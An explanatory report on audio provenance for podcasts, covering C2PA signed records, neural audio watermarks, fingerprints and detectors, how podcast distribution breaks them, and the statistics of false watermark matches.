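# Can cryptographic provenance tell human-made audio from synthetic audio at scale?

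## The question and the route audio takes to a listener

Audio provenance is information about where a sound file came from: who or what produced it, with which tools, and who altered it afterwards. It became a practical concern for podcasting when generative models, which learn from recordings to produce new sound, began to read scripts aloud in voices that pass for human. Synthetic audio is any sound these models generate, including speech and clones of a real person's voice. Synthetic shows are cheap enough to make in bulk, and Quartz described a network whose episodes cost under a dollar each. The trade newsletter Podnews, in *An AI slopcaster returns* (2026), reported on one producer who makes more than 2,000 podcasts a day, totalling over a hundred hours of sound, and does not disclose the use of AI in any of them.

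Nobody can sort audio at that rate by ear, so laws and industry plans rely on marks, which are signals of a file's origin that software can check. Whether marks can sort audio depends on two questions that are easy to confuse: whether a mark can show that audio is synthetic, and whether a mark can show that audio is human-made.

Identifying some audio as synthetic does not establish that the rest is human-made. The company that runs a voice generator knows that its output is synthetic and can mark every file it produces. If software later finds the mark, that is good evidence that a model made at least part of the sound, provided nobody forged it. The absence of a mark is much weaker evidence that a person made the recording, because the audio may have come from a generator that adds no marks, or compression may have removed the mark.

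Marking audio as human-made is harder, because nobody at the moment of recording has the knowledge and control that a generator's owner has. A recorder can sign the file it produces, tying it to a device and a time, but its microphone picks up a loudspeaker playing a cloned voice as readily as it picks up a person. Listeners still have to take the signer's word that a human spoke. The incentives also differ, since someone who passes off synthetic speech as real has good reason to claim a human mark. Quartz reported that Spotify has announced badges with green checkmarks for verified human creators. These badges apply to the creator, so the voice in any one episode could still come from a model.

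### Between human and synthetic

Many shows are neither wholly human-made nor wholly synthetic. At the synthetic extreme, software writes the script, voices it and publishes the result. The best-known case is Inception Point AI. According to Indicator, the company listed 4,749 AI-generated shows on the podcast host Spreaker and claimed to publish 3,000 new episodes a week. Human review was limited in places. Podnews' *More new AI-generated podcasts than human ones* describes a Spanish-language biography show from the company in which an AI tool switches to English to ask for clarification.

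A person can also write a script and have a model speak it, sometimes in a clone of the writer's own voice. A reader of the Australian trade site radioinfo described a friend who podcasts with a cloned voice and AI-assisted scripts. Even if a host like this wrote every word unaided, all of the audio would be synthetic.

AI clean-up reverses that arrangement. A person speaks, and software removes noise and echo. Some tools only filter the recording. Others rebuild the voice with a generative model, so the listener hears generated sound based on a real performance.

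A human show may contain one synthetic segment. One episode of the *Podnews Weekly Review*, a podcast by the journalist James Cridland and the app developer Sam Sethi, opens with a cloned voice (*New podcasts from AI now outnumber new podcasts from humans*, 2026). The voice says that it is a clone and that the next voices will be real. A watermark in those opening seconds would correctly identify them as synthetic but would not show whether the rest of the episode was.

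Alberto Betella of the hosting company RSS.com, whom Cridland and Sethi interviewed in *Fixing podcasting's AI slop and spam problem*, proposes a "substance test" for where along this range a "synthetic" label should begin. Under this test, a podcaster should disclose AI when it made what the listener came for, but need not disclose its use for clean-up, transcripts, background music or a short introduction. Apple's similar but vaguer rule requires disclosure when AI generates a material portion of a show. Listeners seem to hold a similar view. Sounds Profitable's *30% of Podcast Consumers Have Used AI to Discover Podcasts* (2026) reports that audiences distinguish clearly between AI that assists production and AI that replaces the human creator. All of these distinctions require judging how important AI's contribution was, which software that reads marks cannot do. It can at most report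 that a pattern is present in certain seconds, or that a certain tool handled the file.

Audio made by a person can also be dishonest. Cridland and Sethi discuss a batch of imitations of the hit show *The Rest Is History*. Cridland judged them to be human-made because the narrator stumbled over the word "Carthaginian" and left the mistake in. If that is right, a "human-made" label on those episodes would be accurate but wouldn't help a listener find the original.

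### Four ways to identify audio

A signed record states a file's origin and edits, and carries a digital signature that lets software detect later tampering. The main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which calls the record a manifest and presents it to the public as Content Credentials.

A watermark is an inaudible pattern that software adds to the sound and a matching decoder can read. Because the pattern is part of the sound, it can survive a change of file format.

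A fingerprint is a compact description that software computes from the sound and looks up in a database. It adds nothing to the file, and it identifies only audio that somebody has already registered.

A detector is software that estimates from the sound alone whether audio is synthetic. It needs no cooperation from the generator's owner, and it can mislabel human-made audio as synthetic or synthetic audio as human-made.

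Changes made to a file on its way to the public affect these methods differently. C2PA ties a signed record to the file's exact bytes, so even an inaudible change breaks the tie. Watermarks, fingerprints and detectors depend on the sound, which may stay nearly the same even if every byte changes. Much of the field testing of marks has used images and video, and podcasts are distributed differently.

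### From the microphone to the re-upload

A forty-minute interview might begin with two people recording themselves on separate tracks, or with a generator writing both voices to a file. An editor then cuts the tracks, evens out the loudness, mixes in music and exports the result as an MP3. Editing changes both the sound and the bytes. Exporting changes the bytes again and discards detail that people can hardly hear, which is where an inaudible watermark has to be placed. A signed record made at the microphone carries through only if the editing software reads it and writes a new one for the new file.

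The finished MP3 goes to a host, the company that stores the audio and serves it to listeners. In *Top Podcast Hosting Companies by Episode Share (May 2026)*, Livewire Labs counted about 1.9 million new episodes that month. Spotify for Creators served 24.1% of them, Spreaker 12.3% and Buzzsprout 7.1%, so how these three companies handle uploads affects more than two-fifths of new episodes. A host may serve the file exactly as it arrived or re-encode it by decoding the audio and compressing it again. Many hosts also splice advertisements into an episode when somebody downloads it, which is called dynamic ad insertion. Two listeners then receive different files, and no record made in advance can match the bytes of both. A spliced advertisement may also use a watermarked synthetic voice, so a decoder would find a genuine watermark in the file of a human interview.

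Audio usually passes unchanged from the host to the listener's app. The host publishes an RSS feed, a text file that lists the episodes and gives a web address for each recording. Aggregators, the directories and apps that gather feeds from many hosts, copy this text and leave the audio with the host. Downloads are often counted by tracking services, but these only redirect the request back to the host, according to Livewire Labs. An aggregator that wanted to check marks would therefore have to fetch the recordings itself, some 60,000 new ones a day by Livewire's count. It could read a label in the feed with far less work, and RSS.com and Spreaker have both added a voluntary AI disclosure there, but the label is lost when somebody copies the audio.

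Listeners on video platforms do not receive the file the podcaster published. According to YouTube's *Deliver podcasts using an RSS feed*, the platform combines each episode in a submitted feed with the show's artwork to create a new video. YouTube keeps its own copy, and a podcaster who later corrects the audio has to tell YouTube to re-upload it. The sound may also differ, because audio sent this way must not contain dynamically inserted advertisements, according to Blubrry's *Submit Podcast to YouTube and YouTube Music*. One interview can therefore exist in two authorised versions with different bytes and different running times. Apple Podcasts now accepts video too, in a streaming format that delivers an episode in short pieces, so some of its users no longer play the MP3.

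Then a fan takes a forty-second clip from the video, adds captions and posts it. The editing app compresses the sound, and the social network usually compresses it again. Someone else saves the clip and uploads it under another name. Each step rewrites the file, and the clip may leave out the passage that carried a watermark. Field tests have measured how often watermarks survive these changes.

Whole shows get copied as well. In November 2026 Podnews, on its *Podcast Index* page, counted 1,706 Spreaker shows in Apple Podcasts that were also available there from another host, including programmes from NBC News and Vox Media. Re-hosting puts human-made audio on a new server with new advertisements. The count is approximate because the query, which Cridland published in *Data mining the Podcast Index and RSS feeds*, looks for feeds with the same title and number of episodes. It misses copies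 under a changed name and can include a publisher who legitimately runs two feeds. Spreaker has since promised changes, as Podnews reported in *Action on copycat podcasts* (2026). Cridland has also suggested a shared fingerprint service, like YouTube's matching system, but concedes that it would do nothing about imitators who record or generate new audio.

Some synthetic shows take a shorter route. Meta's assistant Muse researches a podcast, voices it and hosts it on Meta's own servers, according to Podnews' *More fake shows on the way, as Meta's Muse gets into podcasting* (2026). Meta therefore controls every step up to the feed and could deliver a mark intact. The producer of 2,000 podcasts a day also hosts his own shows, after failing to find a host that would pay him for advertising, so no outside company handles the files before they reach the aggregators.

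### How many new podcasts are synthetic

The most widely quoted figures come from the Podcast Index, an open directory whose New Feeds Report sorts each day's new podcasts into categories such as likely legitimate, possibly AI-generated and suspected spam. On one day in April 2026, Podnews found that 45.7% of new feeds were labelled possibly AI-generated and 44.6% likely legitimate. Landymore's *Reign In Slop*, citing Bloomberg data, reports that the AI label covered 4,243 of 10,871 new feeds, or 39%, over nine days that spring.

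The longer count deserves more weight because the daily share varies widely. Days after the 45.7% reading, Cridland checked again and found 30%. At the end of April, radioinfo recorded 24.4% of 2,159 new feeds, while *Podcast Index 2026 Data Analysis* (2026) reported 16.7% of 1,387 over a 24-hour window at about the same time. Bulk publishers probably explain much of the variation. Inception Point AI created 269 of the feeds in radioinfo's count. If all of them were labelled as AI, they made up about half of the feeds with that label that day.

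These figures are from spring. By late September, Inception Point had renamed itself Liquid Studios and its network had shrunk to 300 active shows, Podnews reported in *Was Inception Point AI just a PR stunt?* (2026). Other bulk producers were still operating in November, so the share at the end of 2026 could be lower or higher than 39%.

These counts did not use marks. The Podcast Index labels feeds with an AI classifier, and Podnews gives no error rate for it, so the feeds labeled "possibly AI-generated" may not all be synthetic. Livewire Labs also has to identify synthetic shows, because it excludes known text-to-speech shows from its monthly totals. Its analyst John Spurlock wrote that filtering them out takes so much work that he thought about giving up the analysis.

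The number of feeds doesn't measure output or listening either. Quartz cites one network that published roughly 11,000 episodes a day from just over 400 feeds. Audiences can be tiny even when output is large. The producer of 2,000 podcasts a day had 158,208 downloads in thirty days, Podnews reported, and his episodes average about three minutes. If people had played every download to the end, they would have listened for about 8,000 hours that month, while listeners in the United Kingdom alone play 105 million hours of podcasts a week. Downloads also overstate listening, since many apps fetch episodes that nobody plays. A few synthetic shows do reach large audiences. An AI-generated series on the Jeffrey Epstein files passed two million downloads, according to TechRadar's *'Podslop' is a real and growing problem*.

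## What the technical standard lets a signed audio file prove

A C2PA record lets software establish by calculation that a file's bytes have not changed since somebody signed them, and which certificate the signer used. Everything else in the record, including any statement that a model or a microphone produced the sound, is a claim by the signer, and a valid signature shows only that the signer made the claim, not that it is true.

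The current version of the specification is 2.4. The explanation of hashing, signing and trust below is based on version 2.3, C2PA's *Content Credentials* (2026), and the explanation of AI labels is based on C2PA's July 2026 guidance for version 2.4.

### Signing an episode

When a producer exports an interview from editing software that supports C2PA, the software first collects assertions. Each assertion is a single statement about the file, such as which program made it or which earlier recordings went into it.

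One of the assertions is the hard binding, which the software makes by running the file through a cryptographic hash function such as SHA-256. The function reduces any amount of data to a short number. Changing one bit of the file produces an entirely different number, and nobody has a practical way to build a second file with the same number. Every standard record must contain exactly one hard binding, according to C2PA's *Use of Content Credentials to Identify Synthetic and Non-Synthetic Content* (2026).

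The software then writes a claim, which lists the assertions with a hash of each, and signs the claim with a private key. One assertion, the binding assertion, contains a hash of the audio file without its record. The signature directly covers only the claim, but a later change to an assertion or the audio will also show, because the changed part will no longer match its recorded hash.

The signature comes with a certificate in which an issuer confirms which signer holds the key, and C2PA keeps a trust list of the issuers it accepts. The signer is often not the podcaster. Creator Assertions' *Identity Assertion* (2024) explains that the signature comes from the vendor whose software or hardware created the claim, so a valid signature on the interview may show only which company's editing tool signed it. A podcaster who wants to be named in the record can add an identity assertion, an extension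 in which a person or organisation proves control of a digital identity and states their role. C2PA leaves identity out of the core standard to protect privacy.

Certificates expire, and issuers can revoke them. To show that a signature existed at a certain moment, a signer can obtain a time-stamp from an independent authority. Software can then establish, even years later, that the certificate was valid when the signer used it. The time-stamp dates only the signature, so the recording may be much older.

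### Where the record sits

Most tools embed the record in the audio file. An MP3 usually begins with an ID3 tag, which holds the episode's title and artwork. The code in docs.rs' *c2pa 0.84.0* shows that the open-source C2PA library puts the record in that tag, in a frame meant for attached objects, and does the same for the lossless format FLAC. A WAV file consists of labelled chunks, and the record is stored as another chunk, according to the technical site imgkey. An M4A file has the same nested-box structure as an MP4 video, and the record gets its own box.

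Because the record sits inside the file it describes, the hash must leave out the record's own bytes. In one of several methods C2PA offers for M4A, the software reserves an empty box, hashes the rest of the file, signs the claim, and then overwrites the empty box with the finished record. The hash also covers the position of each top-level box, so software can detect if the boxes have been rearranged. A long M4A can carry separate hashes for blocks of sound, so software can check one part at a time.

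The standard supports FLAC, MP3, WAV and BWF, a version of WAV that broadcasters use, according to slides from C2PA (2024). C2PA (2026) announced that version 2.3 added Ogg Vorbis. M4A is supported as part of the MP4 family, and docs.rs' *c2patool*, the manual for C2PA's command-line program, lists it. The standard therefore covers the formats most podcasters publish in.

A record can also sit outside the audio, in a companion file or an online store, with a link in the headers that a server sends with a download. A host could use this method without changing the MP3. The hash in an external record still applies to one exact sequence of bytes.

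### Checking the signature and the file

A checking tool works through the record in roughly the reverse order:

1. It finds the active record. A file can hold several records, one for each tool that handled it, and the last in the list is the one whose hard binding applies to the present file.
2. It verifies the signature on the claim and looks for the certificate's issuer on the trust list.
3. It checks the time-stamp, and whether the issuer had revoked the certificate.
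4. It hashes each assertion again and compares the results with the claim.
5. It examines the records of any ingredients, which are the earlier files that went into this one.
6. It hashes the audio file again, leaving out the excluded bytes, and compares the result with the hard binding.

A record can pass some of these checks and fail others. If the issuer is missing from the trust list, the record may be intact and match the file, but the tool cannot confirm the name on the certificate. If only the sixth check fails, the signer signed the record, but for a different sequence of bytes.

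### How a record labels synthetic and captured sound

The main label for AI is the digital source type, a field that a signing tool attaches to an action such as creating or editing. For a wholly synthetic episode, C2PA recommends a "created" action that gives the time, the name of the generator and the value `trainedAlgorithmicMedia`. This value means a trained model made the file without using existing media as its main input.

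A tool that alters an existing recording first records an "opened" action, which points to the earlier file, and then labels each change. The value `compositeWithTrainedAlgorithmicMedia` covers a recording that a generative model corrected or enhanced, such as a voice recording cleaned up with AI. `compositeSynthetic` covers a mix with at least one AI-generated element, and `humanEdits` covers changes by a person. The field can also mark sound as captured by a device, according to C2PA's *A New Implementation Guide for Content Credentials* (2026).

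An action can also carry a time range, though this is optional because some editing tools cannot supply one. In the guidance's audio example, the record marks a vocal phrase between seconds 68 and 72 as replaced by AI. The guidance also suggests naming the affected track. A signing tool could describe the cloned voice at the start of the *Podnews Weekly Review* episode in the same way, and an app could then report that AI supplied a few seconds of a long human conversation. A separate disclosure can name the model and the degree of human oversight. These details would help a person apply Betella's substance test.

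No step in the checking process tests whether a label is accurate. In May 2026 the Content Authenticity Initiative's *Changelog* (2026) recorded a new option in the command-line program that lets a user who signs a file as an original creation choose its source type. A user could choose "captured by a device" for a cloned voice, and every hash would match. To pass the trust list check as well, the user would need a certificate from an accepted issuer, which could mean stealing a key or finding an approved tool that accepts its users' labels without checking them.

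C2PA openly says that its records show whether provenance information is intact and who signed it, but not whether it is true. *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a report by Microsoft researchers (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026), likewise concludes that trust in the content depends on trust in the signer. The report makes many criticisms of the standard, even though Microsoft co-founded C2PA and has an interest in the standard's success.

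The label "generated by AI" is usually easier to believe than "captured by a device", because someone lying about a file's origin has more reason to claim a human origin than a synthetic one.

### The loudspeaker problem

Even a recorder that works correctly and has an uncompromised signing key cannot prove that a person spoke. If it records a cloned voice from a loudspeaker, the signature is valid, the hash matches and the label "captured by a device" is true, but a listener would be wrong to infer that a human was speaking.

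This argument is based on how microphones work, and this report cites no audio experiment that tests it. The closest documented parallel is an attack scenario from Young and colleagues, in which an attacker re-captures an AI-generated image and signs it as a camera photograph. That attacker needs a stolen certificate, while someone playing synthetic audio through a loudspeaker needs only a working recorder.

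Playing audio aloud takes as long as the audio lasts, so the producer who makes more than a hundred hours of podcasts a day would need at least five recorders running around the clock to re-record it all. That would hardly deter a business, and on a laptop the loudspeaker is unnecessary, because software can feed a stored file to a recording program as if it were microphone input.

A signature can help identify who published a recording, even if it can't show whether a human spoke. If the makers of *The Rest Is History* signed each episode under their own identity, imitators could copy the format and the voices but could not produce the signature. An app could then point listeners to the original, even if the imitations were also human-made.

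### Secure recorders and ordinary laptops

The loudspeaker trick does not require tampering with the recorder. An attacker who can tamper with it has easier options, so Young and colleagues conclude that conventional offline devices, such as cameras and audio recorders, cannot support high-confidence results.

Their reasoning depends on who controls the machine. In a data centre, administrators with an interest in honest signing protect both the keys and the program that writes the records. On most laptops and desktop computers, the owner is the administrator, and the operating system lets an administrator replace or modify any program, including the one that writes C2PA records. A security chip can stop the owner from copying the signing key, but it does much less to stop an altered program from using the chip to sign a false statement.

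The proposed remedy is a secure enclave, a protected part of the hardware that runs code the owner cannot change and could both assemble the record and sign it. Phones are already fairly close to this. Android and iOS can detect whether the owner has removed the built-in restrictions, and can provide cryptographic evidence that the genuine signing program is running. Computers, such as a podcaster's laptop with a USB microphone, are harder to secure because programs would need substantial redesign and the path from the sensor to the enclave would also need protection.

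Since version 2.3, signing certificates can reflect how secure the signing device is, so an app could treat a record from a hardened phone differently from one made on an open laptop. When Young and colleagues wrote in January 2026, there was no guidance on how apps should show that difference to the public. Even the best possible secure enclave would protect the signal only from the microphone onwards, so someone could still play synthetic audio through a loudspeaker and have the device record and sign it.

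### Sixty combinations of results

A checking tool may find a watermark or a fingerprint match as well as a signed record. Young and colleagues worked out what a tool could conclude if it looked for all three. They assumed favourable conditions, in which a secure online service creates and signs the media, applies every method, and keeps databases that link each watermark or fingerprint to a stored copy of the record.

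The record can be present with a matching hash, present with a hash that does not match, or absent. The watermark and the fingerprint each have five states, including finding a stored record that matches, finding one that does not, and failing to reach the database. That makes 75 combinations, of which Young and colleagues list 60 as possible.

Twenty of the 60 combinations give high confidence, and they fall into two cases. In sixteen, the file carries a valid record whose hash matches, and the watermark and fingerprint make no difference. In the other four, the attached record is missing or does not match, but a watermark leads to a stored record whose hash does match the file. Because both cases need a matching hash, a watermark can make up for a stripped record only if the audio data is unchanged.

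Of the remaining 40 combinations, ten give low confidence, 18 give the lowest confidence, and 12 support no conclusion. A fingerprint on its own never gives high confidence, even if it leads to a record with a matching hash. That rating looks too cautious, because a matching hash is equally strong evidence whichever lookup found the record. The rating makes no practical difference for a podcast whose bytes have changed, because its hash will no longer match.

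The one-third figure is a share of the possible combinations, not of files. Some outcomes are far more common than others, and Young and colleagues expect most files to lead to no result until more people use C2PA. They also worked through the combinations on paper, treating images, audio and video together, rather than testing podcast files. "High confidence" means only that the file is the one the signer signed and the statements are the ones the signer wrote. Microsoft can also vouch for the statements when its own servers both generated and signed the media.

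### One advertisement and a re-encoding

Suppose the producer exported the forty-minute interview as an MP3 at 128 kilobits per second, or about 38.4 million bytes. Before signing, the producer added a watermark containing an identifier, and stored a copy of the record online under that identifier. The watermark had to come first because adding it after signing would have changed the bytes, and the file would no longer have matched the hash.

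The host inserts a thirty-second advertisement at the twelfth minute, which adds 480,000 bytes and pushes the rest of the interview further along the file. The host then re-encodes the whole file at 96 kilobits per second, and the listener receives about 29.2 million bytes. The interview sounds nearly the same, but all the compressed data is new.

If the host copied the old tag into the new file, the signature still verifies, the certificate is still valid and the assertions still match the claim. The final check fails because the hash of the new file differs from the one in the hard binding. If the host discarded the old tag, there is no record to check.

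The watermark can serve as a soft binding here. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *Durable Content Credentials* describes how a tool decodes the watermark, reads the identifier and uses it to fetch the stored record. A tool can also find the same record through a different lookup, using a fingerprint. Either way, the listener's app can report that this sound probably comes from an interview registered by a particular signer, with a given date and source type. This is useful, but the recovered record still contains the hash of the original MP3, which does not match the listener's file.

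The possible outcomes for this file, in the ratings of Young and colleagues, are these:

| Watermark | Fingerprint | If the host dropped the record | If the host kept the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readable | Matches | Modified; low confidence | Modified; low confidence |
| Readable | No match | Undetermined; low confidence | Modified; low confidence |
| Unreadable | Matches | Modified; lowest confidence | Modified; lowest confidence |
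| Unreadable | No match | Undetermined; nothing to assert | Undetermined; nothing to assert |

No row reaches high confidence, because the tool cannot tell a harmless change from a dishonest one. Cutting the word "not" from a guest's answer would also leave a readable watermark, a matching fingerprint and a failed hash. Young and colleagues point out that, with fingerprints in general, a small edit can reverse the meaning without changing the fingerprint.

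They also advise public checking tools to show only high-confidence results and leave weaker ones to forensic investigators. An app that followed this advice would display nothing for the interview, even though the producer had signed and watermarked it and stored a backup of the record. The same would happen to any show whose host inserts advertisements after signing, unless the host signs the new file.

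### Re-signing by the host

A host can repair the break, because it still has the producer's original file and knows what it changed. It would first check the producer's record against the upload, while the hash still matches. After inserting the advertisement and re-encoding, it would add its own record, as any tool that changes a file should under C2PA's implementation guidance.

The first action in the host's record would identify the producer's file as the parent. A second would record that the host placed an advertisement between minutes 12:00 and 12:30, with a source type if the voice was synthetic. An app that found a watermark in those thirty seconds could then attribute it to the advertisement rather than the guest. A new hard binding would cover the file the listener receives, so the last check would now succeed and the result would move into the first of the two high-confidence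 cases. Young and colleagues likewise suggest that platforms explore adding records when they transform media after upload.

The listener's app still cannot check the original, because it has the producer's record but not the producer's original file, so it cannot recompute that hash. C2PA instead stores the result of the host's earlier check in the new record, and the listener has to trust that the host reported it correctly. According to C2PA, the host, as the next signer, also implicitly vouches for any change somebody made to the interview before the upload in a program without C2PA support. The host may not intend this, and may never have listened to the recording.

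Each version of an episode needs its own hash and signature. With three advertising slots and ten possible advertisements for each, one episode has 1,000 versions. Hosting companies already assemble these files on their own servers, where signing keys are safest. Even if just the three largest companies re-signed their files, a large share of new episodes would be covered.

Re-signing would restore an unbroken chain from the producer to the listener's download. It would not add evidence that a human spoke, since the host can only pass along the producer's statement about the microphone. The chain would also end at the next company that changes the file. YouTube makes a new video from each episode it takes from a feed, so the host's hash would not match that video either, and YouTube would have to sign it too.

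## How audio watermarks are embedded and detected

An encoder adds a faint pattern, the watermark, to the audio, and a decoder later looks for it without the original recording. In most recent systems, both are neural networks trained together, and this training determines the pattern.

The best-documented audio watermark for speech is AudioSeal, which San Roman, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) presented in *Proactive Detection of Voice Cloning with Localized Watermarking* and released with its code.

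### Hiding a pattern under speech

People have trouble hearing a quiet sound while a louder one occupies the same frequencies. AudioSeal relies on this effect, called auditory masking. Its encoder takes a recording and produces a watermark, a second waveform of the same length that software adds to the recording. To stay inaudible, the watermark has to get louder and quieter with the speech.

During training, San Roman and colleagues penalise audible watermarks. They split the speech and the watermark into frequency bands and short time windows, then compare their loudness in each window. The windows where the watermark is loudest relative to the speech contribute most to the penalty, so making the watermark quieter where it is already inaudible reduces the penalty very little.

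The watermark can therefore be fairly strong. San Roman and colleagues measured the power of AudioSeal's changes at about 1/400 of that of the speech, compared with about 1/6,700 for an earlier system, WavMark. Listeners still rated AudioSeal's audio 77 out of 100, compared with 72 for WavMark's and 80 for the untouched recordings. The difference between the two systems was within the margin of error.

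### Training against simulated damage

MP3 compression also uses masking to decide which detail to discard, so it may remove an inaudible pattern. Developers therefore simulate damage to the audio between the encoder and the decoder during training.

San Roman and colleagues trained AudioSeal on one-second clips from 4,500 hours of recorded speech. In each round, the encoder watermarks some clips. The training program picks five short stretches of each clip and, at random, restores the original speech, inserts silence, swaps in another recording or leaves the stretch alone. It then applies an edit such as noise, echo, a filter, a speed change or compression, most often choosing the edits that the decoder handles worst. The decoder labels each moment of the altered clip as watermarked or unwatermarked. The program uses the decoder's errors to adjust both networks, while the loudness penalty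 stops the encoder from just making the pattern louder.

The decoder also trains on clips with no watermark. Designers of earlier systems often left these out because they assumed every file examined would be watermarked, as in copyright protection. A decoder trained that way is not trained to recognise when a watermark is absent, as it usually is in podcasts.

Compression complicates training because it rounds numbers off. To adjust the encoder, the program must calculate how a slight change in the watermark would affect the decoder's error, but after a slight change, a rounded number either stays the same or jumps. The usual workaround is to run the real compression, then calculate the adjustment as if compression had left the sound unchanged.

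Training a watermark to survive a particular kind of damage can reduce sound quality. Hu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Codec-Internal Latent Audio Watermarking for Neural Codec Robustness*, trained one design with increasing emphasis on EnCodec, a neural codec. The share of message bits that the decoder read correctly after EnCodec rose from 78.8% to 97.1%, while a standard speech-quality score fell from 3.73 to 3.43. The choice of simulated damage also affects robustness. Juvela (2026), in *Cross-Codec Robustness in Speech Watermarking*, trained otherwise identical systems on different neural codecs and found large differences in which other codecs their watermarks survived.

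### Presence, location and a message

AudioSeal works on audio with 16,000 samples (measurements of the sound wave) per second. Its decoder gives each sample a score between 0 and 1. The average score over the file shows whether a watermark is present, with a default threshold of 0.5, and the individual scores show where it is.

The decoder can also read a 16-bit message. It averages its reading of each bit over the watermarked samples, then picks the registered message that differs from the result in the fewest bits. Sixteen bits allow 65,536 different messages, which is enough to identify a generator or a version of one, but too few for a soft binding that gives every episode its own identifier. Livewire Labs counted 1.9 million new episodes in one month, which would need at least 21 bits.

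Averaging the decoder's scores over a whole file is a poor test for podcasts. Suppose a 45-minute human interview contains a thirty-second advertisement in a watermarked synthetic voice. Even if the decoder scores every sample of the advertisement at 1 and everything else at 0, the average is only about 0.01. Software has to examine short stretches separately to find the advertisement, and each stretch adds another chance of a false alarm.

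### SynthID for audio

Google's SynthID also watermarks audio, but much less of its design is public. According to Google DeepMind's *SynthID*, the software converts the waveform into a spectrogram, a picture of which frequencies are present at each moment. It then adds the watermark to the picture and converts the result back into sound. Google DeepMind (2023) announced this method for the output of its music model, Lyria.

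*From Forensics to Ecosystems* (2026) notes that Google does not widely share SynthID's technical specifications. The fullest account, *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025), covers images. It describes an encoder and decoder trained against simulated edits, with separate outputs for the watermark's presence and its message. The paper says that its conclusions about deployment and attacks extend to audio, but the audio networks may have a different design.

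SynthID can also report where in a file it found a watermark, and Google gives the example of a video's soundtrack between 10 and 20 seconds. Google's *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio* says a detected watermark means that Google's AI made or edited all or part of the file. It also says that the watermark may become undetectable after many alterations, so its claim that a missing watermark means Google's AI was not involved is too strong.

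### Watermarks built into generation

AudioSeal can mark any finished recording. Gowal and colleagues chose the same approach for images because one encoder and decoder can serve every current and future model, and engineers can update them without changing the models. But adding a pattern to finished audio always changes it slightly.

Other systems add the watermark while the model is producing the speech. *DuraMark* (Mou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) hides it in the lengths of syllables, measured in frames, or short slices of time. An even number of frames stands for 0 and an odd number for 1. The system assigns each syllable a bit from a chosen sequence, and the model predicts the syllable's length. If the model predicts 11 frames but the bit is 0, the software changes the length to 10 or 12, whichever has the higher probability under the model. The model then generates speech with the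 edited timing.

The decoder needs the expected sequence of bits and a transcript of the recording, which speech recognition can supply. It estimates each syllable's length, *d*, and calculates −cos(π*d*), which is −1 for an even length, +1 for an odd length and 0 halfway between. It multiplies this value by −1 if the expected bit is 0 or by +1 if it is 1, then averages the results over all syllables. Unmarked speech should average close to 0, and watermarked speech should score much higher. The average varies less with more syllables, so longer passages are easier to classify.

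The advantage of this design is that neural codecs, which can smooth away a faint pattern when they rebuild speech, have to keep the timing roughly intact for the speech to sound the same. Its weakness is probably editing. Playing a 20-frame syllable 5% faster shortens it to 19 frames and flips its bit. Cutting a word would match every later syllable to the wrong bit, unless the decoder tried other alignments. Mou and colleagues tested neither change, and all their experiments used Mandarin, in which each written character is one syllable.

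### What users of open-weight models can remove

A company that runs a speech model on its own servers can watermark every file and can give each customer a separate message, so a recovered message can identify the account that requested the speech. *Thrive*, the system in *Learning to Watermark Speech Synthesis Against Model-Driven Reconstruction* (2026), does this without retraining the model.

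Makers of open-weight models publish the trained parameters, usually with the code, and users run the models on their own computers. *P2Mark* (Ren, Yi and colleagues, 2025) points out that when watermarking is a separate step after generation, these users can take the audio before that step or delete the step by changing a few lines of code. Building the watermark into generation does not necessarily stop users from bypassing it. In DuraMark, a user with the code could skip the edit and keep the lengths the model first predicted.

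Ren and colleagues instead put the watermark into the model's parameters. They train an adapter, a small set of corrections to the part of the model that turns its internal description of speech into sound. The corrections depend on the message, and the publisher merges them into the parameters before release, so users have no separate watermarking step to delete. The publisher can also give each release a different message without retraining.

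Another method is to watermark all the training recordings so that the model reproduces the watermark in the speech it generates. Ren and colleagues object that this can lower the quality of the training data and is hard to apply to a finished model.

They also claim that their own watermark is impossible to remove, which is an overstatement. Users could still retrain the parameters, swap out the part that contains the watermark if a compatible replacement exists, or process the finished audio. Merging does prevent the easiest kind of removal, and many users will never try anything harder, but it doesn't help with models that their makers release without a watermark.

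### The chance of a false match

A decoder that reads messages produces bits even when the audio has no watermark. To decide whether a watermark is present, software can compare those bits with an expected message. If every bit from unmarked audio is equally likely to be 0 or 1, the chance that at least *t* of *n* bits match is

P = [C(n, t) + C(n, t+1) + … + C(n, n)] / 2ⁿ

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* bits from *n*. For all 16 bits of a 16-bit message to match, the chance is 1 in 65,536.

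Suppose software checks a 45-minute human interview one second at a time, so as not to miss a short synthetic passage. It makes 2,700 tests. If they are independent, the chance of at least one false match is 1 − (1 − 1/65,536)^2,700, or about 4%. If the software checked 60,000 such interviews, roughly the number of new episodes published each day, it would wrongly flag about 2,400.

Requiring a perfect match also misses real watermarks. If compression leaves each bit with a 95% chance of being read correctly, all 16 will be right in only 44% of watermarked seconds. Allowing a few errors reduces the misses but raises the number of false matches:

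| Message length | Errors allowed | False match in one second | At least one false match in 45 minutes | Watermarked seconds missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 0 | 1 in 65,536 | 4.0% | 56% |
| 16 bits | 1 | 1 in 3,855 | 50% | 19% |
| 16 bits | 2 | 1 in 478 | 99.6% | 4% |
| 32 bits | 0 | 1 in 4.3 billion | 0.00006% | 81% |
| 32 bits | 3 | 1 in 782,000 | 0.3% | 7% |
| 32 bits | 4 | 1 in 104,000 | 2.6% | 2% |

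A detector that accepts a 32-bit message with up to four wrong bits produces fewer false matches and misses fewer watermarks than one that requires a 16-bit message to match exactly. The gain may be smaller in practice, because fitting twice as many bits into a second of sound without making the watermark louder usually makes each bit harder to read.

Pooling evidence from several seconds also helps if the watermark repeats the same message. Suppose software reads three seconds at a time and takes a majority vote on each of the 16 bits. The interview then needs 900 tests, so the chance of a false match falls to 1.4%. If errors in different seconds are independent, the share of watermarked passages missed falls from 56% to 11%, even if all 16 bits must match. Juvela similarly pooled WavMark's readings over whole clips. Pooling an entire episode would cut the chance of a false match to 1 in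 65,536, but the software would miss the watermark in a thirty-second advertisement because most of the votes would come from human speech.

These figures apply when only one message counts as a match. If 1,000 generators each had a registered 16-bit message and software accepted any of them, about 41 of the interview's 2,700 seconds would match by chance. AudioSeal reduces this problem by first checking whether a watermark is present and reading the message only where it finds one.

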